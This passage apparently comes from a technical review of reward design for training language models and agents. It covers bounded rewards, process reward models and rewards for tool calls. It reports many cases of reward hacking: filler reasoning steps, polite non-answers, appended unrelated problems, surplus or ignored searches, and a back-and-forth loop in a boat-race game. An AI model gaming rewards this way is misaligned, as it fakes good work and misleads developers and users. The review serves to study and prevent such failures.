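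| Sigmoid | 5.06 | 1.3 |

The logarithm of the sigmoid has a ceiling of zero and flattens as the score rises, but it has no floor. The model trained with it won 48% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained with the sigmoid won 71% on the same benchmark. A ceiling alone therefore did not match the sigmoid, although the two methods also used different reference scores. The model trained with an averaged reward model, which combines the weights of several models and puts no limit on the score, won 61%, so a more reliable measurement also helped without any cap.

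The sigmoid also strengthens another safeguard, the penalty that developers usually give a language model for drifting from its starting point. This drift is measured by KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. When Fu and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger and kept the unmodified score, the proxy reward fell and the judge preferred more of the answers. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so it makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to a change in the score. Some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from this stronger penalty. Comparing the sigmoid with the unmodified score, each at its best penalty strength, would help show how much.

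The sigmoid reward was also a more useful guide to when to stop training. Answer quality was still high when the reward levelled off, so a developer could stop there without repeatedly running outside tests, whereas the unmodified reward kept rising while quality fell. The result held over two passes through the training data, twice the length of the main comparison.

An earlier set of experiments also supports limiting rewards, but the limit was hard to tune. *ODIN* (2024) clipped the reward model's score to between −*c* and *c*. For answers of the same length, some values of *c* gave better quality than no clipping. But a tight limit of 1 could hinder learning, because the model gained nothing from improving an answer whose score had already reached the limit. *ODIN* proposed splitting the reward model's output into a part that tracks length and a part that doesn't, and training only on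 the second part. In its own tests, this worked better than clipping the score or penalising length.

In Fu and colleagues' study, however, the model trained with ODIN won none of its comparisons and wrote answers about four times as long as the starting model's. The two studies used different models and training settings, and either setup could have favored the study's own method. Small differences in tuning might also explain the sigmoid's lead over its closest rivals, but the collapse with the unmodified score is too large for them to explain.

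### Rare answers with extreme scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a theoretical reason for bounding the score. They write the proxy reward as

$$U = V + X$$

where *V* is the answer's true value and *X* is the reward model's error. The penalty for drifting from the starting model should prevent the trained model from seeking out answers with large errors. They prove that it may fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

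The trained model can exploit such errors by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score and otherwise behaving like the starting model. Suppose it gives answers that score above *t* with probability 10/*t*. However large *t* is, these answers add at least about 10 to its average score. The table gives the resulting KL divergence when the starting model gives such answers with probability 1/*t*² (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−*t*) (a light tail).

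| *t* | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in average score stays the same. The same happens if the 10 is replaced with any larger number, so the average score can rise without limit with almost no penalty. The model's true value is no better than before training, because its ordinary answers haven't changed and the rare ones scored highly because of error. With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10, so the same strategy is heavily penalized. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make true value arbitrarily high.

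They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting. If a model used the best string in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. These reward models don't seem vulnerable to this failure, but the authors warn that future ones might be.

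Even with heavy tails, a bounded reward prevents the failure if the bound applies to each answer. With a limit of 5, answers that the model gives once in a thousand times can add at most 0.005 to its average reward. Applying a saturating function to the policy's average score doesn't work, because a few extreme answers can still push the average up to the flat part of the curve. The two formulas in the dispute over satisficers differ in the same way, since one caps the average number of paperclips and the other caps the number in each outcome. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid applies to each answer, so it meets the condition for preventing the failure.

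Bounding the reward for each answer doesn't correct small, systematic errors. If a reward model adds half a point to every long answer, the trained model can gain from writing at length without reaching an extreme score. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails requires error and true value to be independent, and they acknowledge that this is probably not true in practice. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training on the unmodified score more than doubled the length of the answers while their quality collapsed. Systematic errors could produce this pattern without any heavy tail.

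## Paying language models for reasoning steps

A single score for a language model's whole answer doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. In mathematics, a developer can check the final answer automatically and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Extra steps don't increase this outcome reward, but a solution with an error only in its last line scores the same as one that was wrong from the start. A process reward model gives more frequent feedback by scoring each step of the reasoning, often between 0 and 1.

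Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) cite a language model that solved 42.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, with one attempt at each. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 62.6% when their process reward model picked the best attempt and 57.4% when the most common answer was used. But the language model had not been trained on the process reward model's scores. Once it is, it can learn to write steps that score well but don't help solve the problem.

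### Summed scores pay for more steps

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues tested the effect of adding step scores to the reward for a correct answer. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each solution in their experiments earned

$$R = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K + 5C$$

where $s_k$ is the score of step *k*, *K* is the number of steps, and *C* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Every step with a positive score raises the total, whether or not the solution needs it. Six steps that score 0.9 are already worth more than a correct answer.

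When Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained with PPO, rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With step scores added to the reward, accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training questions and fell further in later passes. The solutions grew longer and their steps contained less, until some steps were a single word or an emoji.

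One solution earned a return of 146.42 on a problem whose answer was the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93, without doing either. Steps near the end that consisted of "ready" and "nothing" still scored 0.12 and 0.13. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had over 140 steps.

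The reward model's training labels probably contributed. To label a step, Gao and colleagues had another language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The label therefore shows only that the model could still reach the right answer after the step. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it usually counts as correct even though it makes no progress.

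Some simple remedies failed. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution, inserted filler and recalculated the return. With a fixed penalty per step, nonsense steps and repeated steps still raised the return. They no longer did when the scores were divided by the number of steps, but a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough still beat the original. Rescaling the scores to a standard mean and spread only delayed the collapse in training, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

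### Clip and Delta on four steps

Their two repairs limit what the steps can add to the total. Clip pays min(*s* − η, 0) for a step with score *s*, and Delta pays the step's score minus the next step's. Under Delta, the second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. Almost everything then cancels:

$$(s_1-s_2)+(s_2-s_3)+\dots+(s_{K-2}-s_{K-1})+s_{K-1} = s_1$$

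Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.95, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.90. With η at 0.9, Clip gives them rewards of 0, −0.20, 0 and 0, while Delta gives them 0.25, −0.22, 0.92 and 0. The table shows how the totals change if the model inserts three filler steps before the last one.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3.47 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| With three fillers that score 0.93 | 6.26 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
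| With three fillers that score 0.20 | 4.07 | −2.30 | 0.95 |

Under Delta, training credits a step with the rewards from that step onward, which add up to the step's own score. The second step, for example, is credited with −0.22 + 0.92 = 0.70. This holds even though the individual rewards look odd, with the first step earning 0.25 because the second is worse. Each step before the last is therefore trained on its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps follow. This removes the reward for length, but it still favours a safe, trivial step over a useful one that might be wrong. Potential-based shaping would not affect that choice.

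The next table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most likely next word and then when it samples at random.

| Training reward | Most likely words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
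| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but improved accuracy only slightly over rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, adding step scores with both Clip and Delta changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose the most likely next word, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when it sampled. The experiments are much stronger evidence that a limit removes the harm than that the step scores were worth adding.

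### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues found a different way to exploit the sum, which credits each step with the total of all scores from that step onward. Their process reward model learned from human judgements of individual steps, and it gives wrong steps negative scores. They show its scores for a nine-step attempt at rotating a complex number. The first three steps describe a plan, and the other six carry it out.

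| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the rewards over reasoning steps makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution, so it learns to describe what it would do and then stop. Training with the summed reward collapsed at training step 25.

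Their alternative scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, here −0.70, and later steps receive zero. In practice they use a softened version, which weights the scores exponentially so that low scores count most. The last column shows a mild form of this weighting, which makes all nine steps less likely and reduces the probability of the first wrong step the most.

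When the reward is the minimum of the step scores, adding good steps can't raise it, so padding no longer helps, but leaving out a risky step can raise it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on this reward alone, the model learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This began at around step 270 in the run they plot, and every experiment without checked answers eventually had the same problem. They blame the reward model, which reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect that nothing follows it. The minimum makes this worse because a real attempt at a hard problem risks a mistake that a polite phrase avoids.

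Checking the final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable in the main experiments, but not in a later run that doubled the process rewards. In that run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the automatic checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

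### Dividing by the number of steps

An average seems to avoid both problems, since it rewards neither a high count nor a single lucky line. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a process reward model that writes out a check of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. One of the rewards they tried was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

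where *k* of the *n* steps are marked correct and *y* is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 if not. The language model learned to split simple operations into many steps. A problem about number bases took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later on, with the same answer.

Splitting steps raises the reward only slightly, from 0.979 to 0.990 if both versions have one step marked wrong and a favourable verdict. But the researchers trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's spread. In a group of these two solutions, the longer one would get +1 and the shorter one −1, the same scores a right and a wrong answer would get. When all the verdicts in a group agree, the model can learn only from differences in the share of correct steps. This kind of rescaling also encouraged farming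 in Metoyer's grid games.

Another of their rewards divided by the number of steps and had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of steps in the solution, and each wrong step −1/*K*. A fully correct solution then earns 1 in total at any length. But the method next subtracted the average step reward μ, taken over all steps in the group, from every single step. The first step of a correct solution is credited with the whole sum, which is

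$$K\left(\frac{1}{K}-\mu\right) = 1 - K\mu$$

before division by the spread. Suppose a group contains one correct solution written as a single step and another written as ten. The average step reward is 2/11, so the single step gets +0.82 and the first of the ten gets −0.82. The model duly learned to put its entire solution into one step.

Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average from every step, and fixed it by averaging over tokens, the word fragments a model writes, up to a fixed maximum length. A developer who divides by the number of steps therefore has to work out the final training signal, including whatever the algorithm subtracts, to know whether it encourages more steps or fewer.

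### Rewarding the points in a critique

Counting steps can go wrong in the same way when the steps are criticisms instead of calculations. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. Rewarding only the right choice gives a weak signal, because a model can guess between two options. In tests of existing models, 20% to 30% of right choices came with a flawed critique, so the researchers also rewarded agreement with human-written critiques.

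The first measure of agreement was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. If the human critic makes two points and the model lists twenty that include both, recall is perfect even though 90% of the list is superfluous.

The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own points that match. The list of twenty points then scores 0.18, while a list of two points, one of which matches, scores 0.5. In long training runs, the model also raised its score by repeating identical criticisms. The researchers then told the language model that measured agreement to check for repetition first.

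Recall had looked like the best choice before training. The researchers' most accurate method used recall and agreed with their labels 94% of the time on 49 hand-labelled critiques. A measure that is accurate on ordinary critiques can still be easy to exploit, because training produces critiques of kinds that were not in the test set.

Limits on the reward didn't prevent the repetition either. The bonus for a good critique had a cap, because it was a fixed amount, and the model received it only when its choice was right, but repetition was still a way to get it.

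### Paying up to the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring every step by having a second language model, the teacher, find the first mistake in each wrong solution. Everything before the mistake counts as a valid start, and everything after it counts as faulty because it rests on a false premise. A setting λ controls how much credit the valid start receives, from no positive credit of its own at λ = 0 to as much as a correct solution at λ = 1.

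Suppose the model writes four solutions of equal length, one correct and three that go wrong halfway. The table shows the training signal for each token.

| Part of the solution | Ordinary GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1.73 | 1.52 | 0.87 |
| Wrong solution, before the mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 | 0.87 |
| Wrong solution, after the mistake | −0.58 | −0.79 | −1.44 |

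With λ = 1, the model can benefit from delaying the hard part of a problem with correct but useless statements. With λ = 0, the valid start gets a slightly negative signal, because the method subtracts the average over all tokens. The signal is negative whenever the correct solutions to a problem are longer on average than the faulty endings of the wrong ones, and the model then can't gain by padding the start. If the faulty endings are longer, the signal is positive. Han and colleagues conclude that λ = 0 is free of length hacking, while a large enough λ can encourage long, meaningless solutions.

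Their experiment fits this. With λ = 1, solutions averaged 1,959 tokens and accuracy on four mathematics tests averaged 64.0%, compared with 1,506 tokens and 65.7% with λ = 0. Ordinary GRPO averaged 1,279 tokens but was only 61.7% accurate, so some of the extra length was probably useful. The researchers also count any solution that exceeds the length limit as faulty from its first word.

### Finding the cheapest exploit in advance

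Each formula has a different easiest exploit, and a developer can often find it before training by scoring a few bad answers. The table compares the four-step solution from earlier, a padded copy with twenty extra steps that score 0.93 each, and a polite phrase that scores 0.95.

| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt, four steps | 3.47 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| The same with twenty fillers | 22.07 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
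| One polite phrase | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Padding scores higher than a real attempt under the sum, the phrase does under the minimum, and both do under the average, but the size of the possible gain differs. Suppose a correct final answer also earns 5 points, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Under the minimum, the phrase scores only 0.25 more than a real attempt, so a model that solves more than one problem in twenty earns more from real attempts. Under the sum, each filler adds reward, so enough of them will outweigh any fixed reward for a correct answer.

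This helps explain why adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems stabilised training on the minimum step reward in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Training on the sum still collapsed at step 25 with the same checked answers. Bounding the step rewards left some exploits in place but made them small enough for a modest amount of reliable feedback to outweigh.

### Where process feedback helped

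Several recent projects got better results with process feedback than with rewards for correct final answers alone. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests. Each project used its own tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Process feedback | With it | Checked answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum score, no checked answers | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, minimum score, a tenth of answers checked | 53.3% | 48.3% |
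| Rahman and colleagues, final verdict after checking each step | 47.4% | 43.9% |
| Han and colleagues, first mistake, strongest teacher | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Some of these leads are less reliable than they look. In the second row, 4.5 of the 5 points come from one of the five tests, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. But the same method led by 3.8 and 2.7 points when Cheng and colleagues started from two other models. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, so the first row leaves out the later collapse into polite phrases. Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one test.

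The lead in the third row stays about the same, at 3.7 points, when Rahman and colleagues average over 16 attempts at each problem, so it is less likely to be luck. It is also the most surprising lead, because their reward model was trained without the correct answers. They created its training labels by having a larger model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. Using a majority vote directly as the reward failed after 150 training steps, when the language model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

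That successful reward depends only on the reward model's final verdict, not on the number of steps, although the reward model reads and checks every step. On three of the tests, accuracy was 33.5% with a version that gave its verdict without checking the steps, compared with 41.1% with the full version. Without rules requiring exactly one answer and nothing after it, the language model learned to fail the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case it gave a wrong answer to a question about a walk, multiplied a small matrix correctly and received the full reward.

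In the Cliff experiments, too, the gain depended on how the method used the teacher. Accuracy was 62.4% when the teacher judged only whole solutions and 65.7% when it also located the first mistake. Wang and colleagues capped and gated their critique bonus, and from about step 70 of 150 training steps onward, models trained with it did better than models rewarded only for the right choice.

In all these set-ups the reward for reasoning is bounded, and in the most successful ones it depends on how the whole answer is judged. They also rely on a judge that is more reliable than the model in training. Han and colleagues normally use a teacher's feedback only on problems that the teacher has solved. When they dropped this check, the strongest teacher's feedback remained almost as useful. But for one of the two language models they trained, feedback from either of the weaker teachers then gave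 slightly lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO (49.7% and 48.3%, compared with 49.8%).

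## Paying language-model agents for tool calls and other actions

A language-model agent works by writing tool calls, short requests in a fixed format that other software carries out, such as a search query or a command to run a program's tests. A hard research question can take dozens of calls, while the final answer earns a single score, so developers have a reason to reward calls along the way. Calls are also easy to count, because a log records each one with the tool's name and arguments, whereas scoring a reasoning step usually takes a second model. But a reward for taking an action is the kind furthest from the goal, and an agent can nearly always make another call.

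### Rewarding the right calls

The chemistry agents in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) answer questions by calling a chain of tools, and the researchers have a list of the calls each question needs. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of the needed calls that the agent made. After 100 training steps with this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model made 18.33 calls per question, although the questions needed 3.15 on average. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. Its recall was 98%, the highest of any version, but in 97% of episodes it used up its call budget without giving an answer.

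A recall reward does not penalize surplus calls, and an extra call might turn out to be a needed one. The researchers switched to F1, the same repair that Wang and colleagues used for surplus criticisms. On a question that needs three calls, an agent that makes those three and fifteen others gets an F1 of 0.29, compared with 0.80 for making just two of the three. Agents trained on any of three F1 rewards stayed within 0.1 of the needed number of calls and always finished. The F1 score for choosing tools rose from 32.8 to 95.4 out of 100. The researchers ran this test without the usual warm-up on worked examples so that any flaw in a reward would have its full effect. A recall reward might do less harm to a model that had already learned when to stop.

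Other projects give partial credit for a call that is nearly right. In *Tool-R0* (2026), the tool's name carries a weight of 0.2, the argument names 0.3 and their values 0.5, so a call with only the values wrong earns about half. The model also earns some reward for output that the software can read, so it gets feedback before it can make working calls. Partial credit encourages guessing, because the scoring matches each needed call with the best remaining attempt. *Tool-R0* therefore multiplies the score by a factor that falls when the agent makes extra calls. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scales down its partial credit in a similar way. The project also cut the reward for valid formatting to a small part of the total once the model reliably produced valid output.

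A multiplier is gentler than a fixed penalty for each surplus call. If an agent makes the three needed calls and seven others, a penalty of 0.2 per surplus call turns a score of 1 into −0.4, which is worse than making no calls. A positive multiplier reduces the reward but keeps it above zero, so the agent still scores higher than if it had made no calls.

These rewards all depend on a list of the right calls. A designer can write one for a chemistry question with known steps, but usually not for open-ended research or a bug in unfamiliar code.

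### Rewarding good habits in code repair

Without such a list, a designer can reward habits that usually accompany good work. Two Stanford students tried this in a small 2026 course project. They trained a controller, a network of about 7,000 parameters, to choose each action in repairing a faulty Python program. The controller could run the tests, finish, or have a fixed code-writing model edit the program or write a new test. An episode lasted at most 20 steps, and finishing with all the visible tests passing earned 1 point.

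One version of the reward added bonuses for careful checking. The agent earned 0.05 points for a new valid test, 0.10 for a new test that caught an existing bug, 0.05 for each test that stopped failing, and 0.02 for running the tests after an edit. The table gives results on 29 held-out problems, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Reward or method | Problems solved | Calls to the code-writing model per problem |
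|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.6% | 4.84 |
| Passing the tests, minus a charge for computing costs | 78.2% | 3.42 |
| Passing the tests, plus bonuses for checking | 0% | 9.04 |
| Actions chosen at random | 48.3% | 3.17 |
| One attempt by the code-writing model, no controller | 79.3% | 1.00 |

With the bonuses, the controller solved no problems in any of five runs, which is worse than choosing at random. It ran the tests on 31% of steps and chose to finish on 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for the controller that was penalized for computing. Four of the five runs had solved 80% to 90% of the problems early in training, so in those runs the controller gave up a working strategy.

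This is unsurprising given the size of the bonuses. If the two bonuses for tests add up, a new test that catches the bug earns 0.15 without fixing anything. The reward also included two penalties of 0.02, one for repeating an action and one for writing redundant tests. Even if every test incurred both, ten tests would earn 1.1 points, more than a successful repair. The bonus for reducing failures also had a familiar fault, the lack of a matching penalty for new failures, so an agent could earn it repeatedly by breaking the program and fixing it.

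The students had already tried rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controller still collapsed. Another edit made that bonus available again, and the other bonuses remained in place.

The project is too small to show how a large agent would respond. The controller trained only on passing tests barely changed during training, and no controller did better than a single attempt by the code-writing model. But five out of five runs failed after most of them had been succeeding, which is good evidence that the bonuses caused the failures in this setting.

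### A boat race in text

The AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) are small grid games for studying failures of this kind. In some of them, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. In the boat race, the agent should drive laps round a ring-shaped track, and it earns reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction the arrow points. It can also earn this reward repeatedly by stepping back off an arrow tile and entering it again.

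In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and had language models play them. Each episode of the boat race lasted up to 50 steps. The first five rows of the table show existing models, and the last row shows smaller models after reinforcement learning on the observed reward.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
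| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, after training | about 22 | near 0 |

In one episode, GPT-5-mini alternated between two tiles from step 36 onward. It continued even after its written reasoning included a remark that it had been going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the prompt described neither the goal nor the reward, so the model may have been lost. Its average scores don't settle the question because its hidden score was higher than its observed reward.

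The trained models are much better evidence. Before training, they scored near the minimum in this game, with no such gap between observed reward and hidden score. Training with GRPO raised the observed reward to about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero, because the models had learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The same loop appeared at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, although the largest model's run stopped before fully converging.

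Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to poor exploration. They argue that the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so they never try a whole lap. The table suggests that the reward itself also contributed. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove nearly perfect laps and earned 24.1, only about 2 points more than the trained models earned by repeating the loop. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the maximum observed reward at about 50, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect laps earning half as much.

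A simple rule would produce scores like these if every second tile had an arrow, entering an arrow correctly earned 3 points and each step subtracted 1. Fifty steps of driving laps would pass 25 arrows and earn 75 − 50 = 25 points. Fifty steps of going back and forth would also enter an arrow 25 times and earn the same score, so a model that discovered laps would gain no extra points by driving them.

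Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. A training method that credits individual steps made no difference in two games other than the boat race. In one of those, where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Showing the model more of its own recent moves didn't help either. A small bonus for more random output didn't stop the boat-race loop, and a bonus ten times larger made training collapse into incoherent text.

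All these remedies change how the model learns, not the reward. If the reward barely favours laps, the reward itself needs to change. Under the assumed reward rule, the designer could reward an arrow only if it is the next one round the track after the last rewarded arrow. Going back and forth for fifty steps would then earn 3 − 50 = −47 points, while laps would still earn 25. The models might still fail to discover laps, but they would no longer score well by going back and forth.

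### Paying for searches only when the answer is right

A search agent rarely has a track with a known next checkpoint, so developers use the final answer to decide whether its searches deserve a reward. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents to search with a tool that is sensitive to the exact keywords. An agent may have to rephrase its query many times, so the designers wanted to encourage persistence. If *y* is the score for the answer and *N* the number of tool calls, these two parts of the reward come to

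$$0.9y + \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\times 0.9y$$

The bonus is capped at 30 calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing however many searches preceded it. The designers argue that an unconditional reward could encourage redundant searching. They also penalise malformed and repetitive episodes.

For a fully correct answer with *y* = 1, the total is 0.92 after five calls and 1.035 after thirty. An agent that can answer after five calls therefore gains by making 25 unnecessary ones, and would still gain if they spoiled up to about 11% of its answers. The cap keeps this incentive small, but GRPO's rescaling can enlarge it, as it did with the number of reasoning steps in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

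With a gate, the Stanford controller would have received no reward for writing tests unless it also repaired the program. But a gate also makes rewards sparse again, so it works best when the starting model already answers some questions correctly.

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* also recommends gating the reward on correctness once an agent exploits a reward with several parts. This advice comes from Verma's own training runs on one or a few GPUs, including five versions of a search agent, so it deserves less weight than a comparison that changes only the gate and repeats each run several times.

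Verma doesn't conclude that developers should reward only the answer. In the search-agent runs, training collapsed when the reward was only the answer's F1 score, but not when the reward had several parts. Agents also made excessive tool calls when no part of the reward concerned their behaviour. Rewarding behaviour can therefore stabilise training, although it can also corrupt it.

### Searches that don't affect the answer

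A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used what it found. Suppose an agent can name the capital of Australia from memory. It can run thirty searches, ignore the results, answer "Canberra" and collect *LexiHorizon*'s full bonus, provided it avoids the penalty for repetition. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The agent earns the rewards for correctly formatted calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. The danger is that the agent will do the same with a question it can't answer from memory, inventing an answer that looks researched.

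*Proof-of-Use* addresses this problem by giving pieces of retrieved evidence identifiers and tying rewards to them, so that the agent earns reward for using particular evidence rather than just for making a call. The gate now requires the answer to be both right and grounded in something the agent retrieved. However, an agent can name a source more easily than it can rely on one. A developer can test for reliance by altering the retrieved text and checking whether the answer changes. If the agent still answers "Canberra" after the developer edits every retrieved page to name another city, it was probably answering from memory, although it might have had good reason to distrust the pages.

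Agents can search too much even without a bonus. *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for accuracy make excessive calls, because an extra search might help and isn't penalized. The AI that keeps making sure its one car is pink has the same incentive.

A penalty for every call would stop this, but it can make agents give up. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, a question that takes eight calls and has a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 points, so the agent scores better by guessing immediately. Çağatan and Zhao saw a similar effect in a game where the agent has to cross an island to a goal and loses a point for every step. Most of their models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early. The researchers think the models mistook water for the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering.

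*LightSearcher* is more selective, penalising surplus calls only on questions that the model can answer correctly from its own knowledge, where it gains little from another search. Surplus calls are those beyond the fewest recorded for that question. The model can still search freely when it needs to. *LexiHorizon* encourages searches, but it addresses different questions, where a model whose first five queries used the wrong keywords may need a sixth.
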